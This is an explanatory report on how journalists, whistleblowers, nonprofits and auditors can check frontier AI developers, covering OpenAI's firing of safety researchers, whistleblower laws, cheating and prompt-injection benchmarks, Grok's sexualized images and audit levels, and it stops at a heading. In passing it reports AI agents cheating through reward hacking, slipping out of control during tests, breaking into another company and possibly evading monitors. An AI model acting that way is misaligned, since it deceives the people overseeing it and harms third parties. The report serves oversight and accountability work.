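A reporter who hears a claim from one insider normally looks for a second person with first-hand knowledge, asks for documents and asks the company for a response before publishing. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, is a typical example. The Journal's reporters interviewed safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, spoke to unnamed people who knew of a related dispute inside the company, and asked the man OpenAI suspected of leaking whether he had done it. They also printed an OpenAI spokeswoman's replies. Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated a leak and then dismissed the researchers, but they disagree about why. More interviews would probably not settle that, because OpenAI holds the records of its investigation.

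A measurement can support an anonymous account. In 2025 the research group HonestAGI compared Pangu Pro, a new model from the Chinese company Huawei, with a model from its rival Alibaba. AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), a newsletter for AI whistleblowers, reports that the correlation between the two models' parameters was 0.927, and that it rarely exceeds 0.7 for similar models. An anonymous author who claimed to work at Huawei wrote that one of its teams had repeatedly taken competitors' trained models and presented them as its own. Huawei acknowledged only that it had referred to open-source work, which it called common practice. Other researchers can repeat the comparison, but the allegation of deliberate copying rests on an author whose identity readers can't check. The author also complained that Huawei had favored the team accused of copying over one that trained its models from scratch,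 which suggests a grievance.

A regulator needs stronger evidence to punish a company than a newspaper needs to publish a story, because the company can demand to see the regulator's evidence and contest it in court. A source known only to the reporter can't testify, and someone must be able to explain where a leaked document came from. Published reporting is more useful to a regulator as a reason to ask questions or issue a subpoena, which may produce the original records, than as evidence.

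### From source to official response

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down in the face of media coverage, and the law had given him little protection, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report illegal acts, did not help them because many of the risks they feared were legal.

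Reporters can confirm exit agreements relatively easily, since any departing employee who received one can show them the text. Officials responded more slowly, mostly through legislation. Senator Chuck Grassley cited AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements when he promoted his federal whistleblower bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts that stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities.

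Reporting on the Hugging Face breach drew a quicker response. The New York Times reported that, months before the breach, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter dated October 29 in which 20 House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, raised this with Sam Altman. The lawmakers pointed out that OpenAI's August 31 answer to an earlier letter from Casar had not mentioned the warnings. They asked 11 sets of questions and wanted replies by November 13.

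A letter like this can't compel an answer, but the reporting gave lawmakers an independent account to compare with OpenAI's, which revealed an omission. OpenAI also announced that when it replayed the breach, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. An outsider would need both the monitors and the original records to check that claim.

The third case began on September 1, 2026, when the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Safety researchers often catch misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works, so a regulator would want to know about such a change. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", although he too worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor, and within weeks the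 company was looking for the site's source.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had argued for keeping models' written reasoning readable. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its review of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had helped write a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't see. The proposal resembled an earlier draft by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Balesni says he showed Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorized him to discuss it. Meanwhile, METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyze the records of the breach.

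Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. In September the investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three on October 1, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

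OpenAI's research leaders defended the firings in a statement reprinted in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described publicly. They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said they were finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. A company in OpenAI's position has reasons to be strict, because competitors would value the design of its models and disappearing messages prevent it from checking what its staff sent.

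The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their firings. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove that access, and that she immediately reported a sensitive message she had opened by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to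 The Information.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. The company says it agrees with the recommendations in their parting letter, which included keeping its promise to embed outside auditors. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers this weak evidence, because OpenAI would say so whether or not it meant it. He also accepts that the company may have legal or ethical reasons to keep the details private. The 20 House Democrats have asked what the researchers shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. An authority that could demand the investigation file would have a much better chance of getting answers.

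Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its silence about the details creates a problem for outside evaluators, who rely on staff to tell them which records exist and how to read them. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

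Anthropic has published a rule of this kind as part of its agreement to give METR employee-like access. Its employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which Anthropic considers likely to leak. Staff therefore know what they may share, but the exception covers the subject of the Astra story, because a model's architecture can determine whether anyone can follow its reasoning.

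### Who may report what, and to whom?

Whistleblower laws give employees a safer option than leaking, if their case fits the legal definitions. The table compares the rules in California and the European Union with the main US federal proposal.

| | California | European Union | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | SB 53 in force since January 2026 | Reporting tool since November 2025; legal protection since August 2, 2026 | Still pending on November 5, 2026 |
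| Who may report | Employees, but only some may report dangers that break no law | People with a professional connection to the provider, including contractors and former employees | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | Violations of law; catastrophic risks | Violations of the AI Act | Violations of federal law; security weaknesses; failures to respond to a serious danger |
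| To whom | Government authorities; people in the company who can act | The Commission's AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress; people in the company who can act |

California already protected employees who reported violations of law to a government agency, and SB 53 widened what they can report by giving AI companies new duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may now report that a large developer concealed a critical safety incident, misled the public about catastrophic risk or ignored its own safety framework. Outsiders can't check for most of these violations themselves.

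When a danger involves no violation of law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The Institute for Law & AI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would fall just short of that definition, and that employees can rarely predict the harm from a new technology so precisely. New York's existing law covers significant harm to even a single person. The California rules do not protect contractors, although frontier developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior.

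The statute, whose text FindLaw publishes, lets covered employees report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or covered colleagues with authority to investigate. It does not mention journalists or outside evaluators. This section would therefore not have protected what Korbak told METR, though it might have protected warnings he gave his own managers. A covered employee who sues over a dismissal must show that their report probably contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, so a lawsuit is the greater deterrent.

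SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. The attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. However, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

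The EU gives insiders a simpler route. They can submit documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without revealing who they are. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that the AI Office should tell them within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a separate complaints tool open to any person or organization, but it requires identification and does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build products on such a model can report breaches of those duties through a third channel. A newspaper or nonprofit with evidence that a frontier developer had broken them could not use any of the three channels unless it persuaded an insider to file the report.

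The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. Successful claimants would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay. No contract could waive these rights. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September by asking for unanimous consent. He and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

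The bill would cover reports of a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger, so reporting the danger alone would not be enough. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that a company could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection. They also criticize the bill for leaving out violations of state AI laws, which are the main laws on frontier developers in the United States. The bill would not protect an outside evaluator's employees who discover, for instance, that a developer has misreported their test results, because they are not themselves employees or contractors of the developer. Nor would it protect someone who goes to the press after official channels fail. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to both groups.

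### How would an AI whistleblower program work?

Protecting employees from retaliation limits what they lose but gives them little reason to come forward. Beri and Baker propose an industry-wide office that would investigate tips and reward the people who sent them. They based the design on 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, which they picked at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and researched for up to three hours each.

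Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of these whistleblowers, and four received death threats. At least 87 percent appeared to have a moral motive, compared with 27 percent who had a financial one. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so these figures don't show that money is ineffective as an incentive. Beri and Baker acknowledge a more serious weakness, which is that the sample contains only famous and successful cases. It therefore can't show what stopped other people from reporting, or how many tried and failed.

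They make ten recommendations. The office should:

- pay whistleblowers a large share of any resulting penalty;
- set penalties high enough to cancel out the gain from breaking the law;
- forbid retaliation, and preferably look for it without waiting for complaints;
- offer witness protection when someone receives threats of violence;
- accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform;
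- secure its own computers so that hackers can't identify its sources;
- have enough staff and money to process tips well;
- publicize the program, including through mandatory training at companies;
- earn insiders' trust, for example through public endorsements;
- advise people who are unsure whether what they saw is a violation.

Some of these, such as the rules on penalties and retaliation, would need new legislation. The reward could follow the model of the SEC, the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI unless the penalties are very large, because AI staff may be giving up lucrative careers. The reward must still be smaller than the penalty. If, hypothetically, a company were fined $10 million and the informant received $12 million, the two could arrange a violation and split the $2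 million profit. Auditors might receive less or nothing, since finding violations is already their job.

A reward set as a percentage of the penalty is small when the penalty is small. SB 53 caps most penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 10 to 30 percent reward would be at most $100,000 to $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo risked. Matching his stake would take a penalty of about $6.7 million at 30 percent, or $20 million at 10 percent. The EU's maximum fine, which is at least €15 million, could support a reward of €1.5 million to €4.5 million if the EU chose to pay one. The federal bill offers no rewards, and neither it nor SB 53 would help much with a legal danger, because there would be no penalty to share.

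Rewards might also attract false tips. Beri and Baker argue that these do little to reduce compliance as long as the office rarely acts on them, since companies are deterred from breaking the law only if obeying it keeps them out of trouble. Sorting false tips from true ones would still take staff time.

### What do leaks and tips miss?

Newspapers choose stories that readers will care about. Rogue agents that break into another company make a better story than a poorly maintained access log, even if the log matters more to a regulator. Commercial interest also affects the choice. The Information's story concerned safety, but also a technical advance that competitors and investors would want to know about, which helps explain why OpenAI pursued the leak so hard.

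At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample held a grudge, often alongside a moral motive. A grudge is a reason to check a source's claim against documents, though it doesn't make the claim false. Kokotajlo's warning was easier to believe because he had risked so much money to be able to give it. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, that kind of costly action is informative.

The most sensitive facts are the hardest to get because so few people know them. Anonymity offers a source little protection when only five people attended the meeting that a newspaper describes. Countries that want to check one another's compliance with an AI agreement would face the same difficulty. According to AIWI's summary of research on such agreements, the inspected party can hide violations, intimidate potential whistleblowers or select staff for loyalty, so whistleblower programs are of limited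 use in areas such as national security.

Companies can also restrict information after a leak. Balesni first circulated Greenblatt's proposal in an internal channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist. If a company moved such discussions to a group of five, the next leaker would be much easier to identify, and fewer people could warn a regulator about the models it was designing.

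## What can academics and nonprofits find without permission?

Academics and nonprofits don't need an agreement with a company to study the products it sells, the documents it publishes or the power plant beside its data center. These are hard for the company to hide, unlike a meeting, which it can limit to five people.

### Tests of released models

Anyone with an account can give a model many tasks and count how often it misbehaves. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan, an American AI security startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

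To measure reward hacking, Gray Swan ran the models as agents in 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The ranking changes with the hazard. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for an open model from Nvidia.

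Gray Swan wants cheating rates very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. If an agent cheats 0.8 percent of the time and has 100 independent chances, the probability that it cheats at least once is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 percent. At a cheating rate of 4.1 percent, the probability is about 98 percent.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, gets different numbers from a similar test, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11 percent, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 percent. Any OpenAI model on that list therefore did much worse than Opus 5.5, whereas Gray Swan ranks several OpenAI models above it. The two groups used different tasks and may have tested different versions of the models. Both found that Grok cheats far more often than Claude, and a regulator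 can trust a large gap that two groups found separately more than either group's exact figures.

Test results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that scores the work. Some of the tasks are linked in a chain to approximate longer assignments. Flaws in a benchmark can also let a model score highly without doing the work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring design flaws and presents a tool that uses coding agents to search a benchmark for such exploits.

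Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has ties to companies it tests. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, and its co-founder Zico Kolter is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI's model had the best result on cheating, but Nvidia's had the worst on prompt injection, so the ties do not obviously lead to good results. A regulator with doubts could buy access to the same models and repeat the tests.

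### How outside counts of Grok's images led to official action

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so researchers could count them without help from xAI.

The European nonprofit AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok generated for about 8,500 users between December 25 and January 1. It did not select them by content. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53 percent showed people in minimal attire, most of them women. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages, and it classified 2 percent of the images as showing people aged 18 or younger. Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, monitored Grok's account for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying"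 images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images over the 11 days of its study. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* describes the method. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images, or 65 percent, as sexualized, and CCDH applied that share to the about 4.6 million images Grok had made in that period.

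CCDH used the same method to estimate that 23,000 of the images sexualized children. That estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put it off by about 20 percent in either direction. Software that guesses ages from pictures adds an error of unknown size. The true number could be lower than 23,000, although Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" that many.

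Officials used these findings within days. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in mid-January, his office cited the finding that more than half of 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing (Engadget, *California is investigating Grok over AI-generated CSAM and nonconsensual deepfakes*). He sent xAI a cease and desist letter on January 16 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). A week later, 35 attorneys general sent a letter demanding further action. The Illinois attorney general's announcement of that letter cited the figure of 6,700 images an hour (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI*, 2026).

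Outsiders could also check whether the company had fixed the problem. X limited image generation to paying subscribers after January 9. When AI Forensics measured again on January 13 and 14, fewer than 10 percent of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal attire. But CCDH found that 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on January 15, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

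Decisions about whether X broke the law have taken much longer. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its investigation in January. Ofcom's *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content* explains that by October the regulator had used its formal powers to examine how X assessed risks and handled complaints, but had not reached a decision. Vergnolle reports that the European Commission's investigation was still open on December 3, and that X's risk reports had never mentioned Grok. The public images were enough to show the harm within two weeks, but not what X had known or how it had assessed the risk.

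### What a model's answers can't show

Black-box tests reveal little about how a model was trained, because different training can produce the same answers. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous virus may never have learned how, or it may have learned and then been trained to refuse. The difference matters to a regulator because, if the model did learn, someone might remove the refusal and get the instructions.

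Outsiders can't query unreleased models, and a released model may behave differently inside the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company puts safeguards on its public models but omits or removes them during training and experiments. It adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026), and outsiders could not have found the rest by testing its public models.

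Rare failures are hard to find even in released models. If a model passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A model that passes a thousand tests could therefore still have a failure rate of 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is doubtful for models that can tell when they are being tested.

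### Checking promises against published documents

Stanford's *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer reveals how much computing power it used for training. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition changed some of the indicators and covered different companies, so part of the fall may come from these changes. A high score does not mean a company's models are safe, because a developer could earn points for describing a weak safety test in detail.

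Safety scorecards try to judge the precautions themselves. For its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, had a panel of experts grade eight companies, and the best grade was a C+. The panel used companies' answers to a questionnaire as well as public documents, so the index depended partly on their cooperation. Its grades summarize expert opinion, and a regulator could not base a penalty on them.

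Other groups follow a single company's commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026) monitors the 20 concessions OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for permission to restructure. *OpenAI Report Card* grades the company on its agreement with California and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It objects that nine of the foundation's 11 directors are also directors of the for-profit company. Anyone can check this overlap, but whether it defeats the agreement's purpose is a matter of judgment, and the report card plainly reflects a low opinion of OpenAI.

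A watchdog also needs to know how a company's promise was worded when it applied. ConductAtlas (2026) automatically records changes to companies' web pages, with the time and a digital fingerprint of each version. In September it detected that OpenAI had removed a link to an article about the Hugging Face breach from its Frontier Governance Framework page. That change was trivial, as most probably are, but the same records would show if a company quietly weakened a commitment before breaking it.

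#### Did OpenAI breach SB 53?

The Midas Project, an American nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has compared OpenAI's documents with its conduct and accused the company of violating SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

The group first made this accusation in February 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).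 OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

In September the group made a simpler accusation, that OpenAI had not followed its own safety framework. In its Frontier Governance Framework, from May, OpenAI says it will assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied and pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed the models. The Midas Project says that the older framework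 does not cover loss of control.

Anyone can check the September accusation by reading the three documents. They show that OpenAI did not publish the tiers, but not whether its staff assigned them privately. A court might also have to decide whether the promise to assign tiers was a promise to publish them. The February dispute is harder to settle from outside because it depends on how autonomous the model was, which OpenAI assessed partly through its own experts' judgment.

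In February, California Attorney General Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state's public actions have since focused on OpenAI's security incidents. Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and his office issued a subpoena around the start of October. In the announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the office also invited anyone with information about similar incidents to come forward.

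He sued on November 16. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, and that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as court-ordered changes. Neither claim rests directly on SB 53, but the complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own internal policies. That accusation resembles the Midas Project's argument, though the state has not publicly credited the group. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information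 and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

Nonprofits can't enforce SB 53 themselves because it gives private parties no right to sue for this kind of violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). In November, four nonprofits instead sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under California's unfair competition law. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports for several of the incidents it describes. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, so the companies may try to end the case by arguing that the nonprofits lost neither. If the case survives, the nonprofits could use the court's powers to demand internal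 records that aren't public.

### Satellites and thermal cameras

Training a frontier model takes buildings full of chips that use as much electricity as a city and turn nearly all of it into heat. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, uses that heat to estimate the capacity of data centers. Its researchers find the cooling equipment in satellite images, count and measure the fans, and calculate how much heat the equipment can remove. That cooling capacity limits how much power the chips can use for long periods. The researchers also consult building permits and company statements.

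In January 2026 Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 data center near Memphis, Tennessee, was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that it had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, roughly a third of what a gigawatt would require. If each chip and its supporting equipment used a round 2 kilowatts, that cooling would be enough for 175,000 chips, while a gigawatt cluster would have 500,000.

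A regulator could use such estimates to find out which companies can train very large models and whether a company has understated its capacity. The images can't show what the chips are doing. A data center looks much the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, and the owner may rent it to someone else. Estimates are also less reliable when the equipment is indoors or has an unfamiliar design.

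A dispute over pollution at xAI's first Memphis data center depended on how many gas turbines were running. xAI installed turbines there in 2024 without air permits, which county officials accepted because they considered portable turbines exempt for up to 364 days. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. That spring, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that opposed the turbines, obtained aerial photographs showing 35 at the site. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said only 15 were on. Thermal images from another flight in April showed heat coming from at least 33.

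The images were strong evidence against the mayor's claim, though they captured a single moment and did not measure pollution. They did not establish whether xAI had broken the law, which depended on the exemption. xAI said its temporary turbines complied with all applicable laws. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department granted the permit for 15 turbines. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear in a general rule on gas turbines that portable ones are not exempt from air permits. The rule supported the nonprofit's legal argument but came about a year and a half after the turbines arrived.

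### What legal risks do outsiders take?

Researchers can usually look at a building from the air legally, but testing a model often means breaking the company's terms of service. These terms typically forbid users to get around safeguards, which anyone testing those safeguards has to do. Companies can respond by closing the tester's account. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films. Such bans can stop a project halfway and make other researchers avoid topics that might annoy the company.

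In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to suspend the accounts of good-faith researchers, and not to sue those who follow rules on disclosing what they find. Because a malicious user could pose as a researcher, the paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants, or that companies let people appeal suspensions. A safe harbor could also be written into law. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

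Researchers also need a way to report what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up paper by Longpre and colleagues, points out that a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models too, so a report to a single developer may leave the others exposed. The paper proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a coordination center that would pass each report to every affected company. Regulators could compare and reproduce flaws more easily from standard reports than from social media posts.

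Some tests need a change in criminal law, because researchers who check whether a model will produce sexual images of children may commit a crime if it does, whatever the company promises them. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorized testers do this work. The groups that counted Grok's images avoided part of the problem by examining images that others had already requested.

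Critics of a company may also end up in court. In 2023 X sued CCDH, which had gathered posts from the platform to study hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that it aimed to punish the group for its speech. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on the Midas Project and on Encode, a nonprofit that had supported SB 53. The Decoder reports that the recipients say OpenAI demanded private communications about the law and information about their funders, which they saw as intimidation. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve evidence for its litigation with Musk. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena, and sources may hesitate to talk to a group whose messages the company could obtain.

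The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right of access to some data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can apply for non-public data if they need it to study risks to society. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them and keep the data secure. A simpler procedure, open to researchers at nonprofits, covers data that is already public. Journalists have no separate right of access. A journalist working with a qualifying nonprofit might be able to use the simpler procedure, but a commercial newspaper would struggle to show that it is independent of commercial interests.

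The Commission enforced these rules in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The right to access data is of limited use for overseeing frontier developers because it covers only platforms and search engines. A researcher could use it to study how Grok's images spread on X, but not to see how xAI trained Grok.

The limits of acceptable research are least clear when outsiders break into a company's systems. Suppose a security firm sends AI agents into a frontier developer's business systems through a flaw in third-party software, and the agents reach customers' contact details before they stop. The firm could say it followed the usual standards for security research. The developer could answer that the firm broke the rules of its bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws.

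Such a break-in would show how well the developer's defenses hold up against a determined attacker, which regulators can't learn from a scorecard. But it would also expose the details of customers who had not agreed to the test. Bug-bounty programs usually tell participants to stop once they have demonstrated a flaw and not to look through other people's data. A safe harbor would need a similar limit, and a third party would have to decide whether a researcher had respected it. The best evidence of how far the agents went would probably be in the developer's own logs.

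## What do evaluators learn when companies let them in?

An evaluator whom a company lets in can read its logs, question its staff and test models that outsiders can't buy. Until recently, companies mostly offered less. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of deception, hacking and laboratory planning, among other things. Such tests measure what a model can do. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to let evaluators work in their offices and also examine how the companies use and monitor their models.

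### What would a full audit cover?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as an outside check in which the auditor verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. A company that truthfully states that nobody monitors its agents at night, for example, could pass the first part and fail the second.

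The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. It would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm without being released. An auditor might need to see the model, training processes, governance records and how the company allocates its computing power. Each conclusion would expire once the facts behind it changed.

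The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to show readers how much an auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor must assume | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | That much of what the company supplies is accurate | Best current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less; the auditor relies less on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
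| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Less again, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same full range | Very little; the auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims it monitors everything its agents do. At the lowest level of access, an auditor might test the monitor on examples the company provides. With more access, the auditor could inspect past alerts and ask staff how they handled them. To reach the highest level, the auditor would also have to rule out a second set of agents hidden from the monitor. Brundage and his colleagues say current methods cannot do this, and they propose research to develop ones that can. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the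 paper's recommendations.

### What did METR find at OpenAI?

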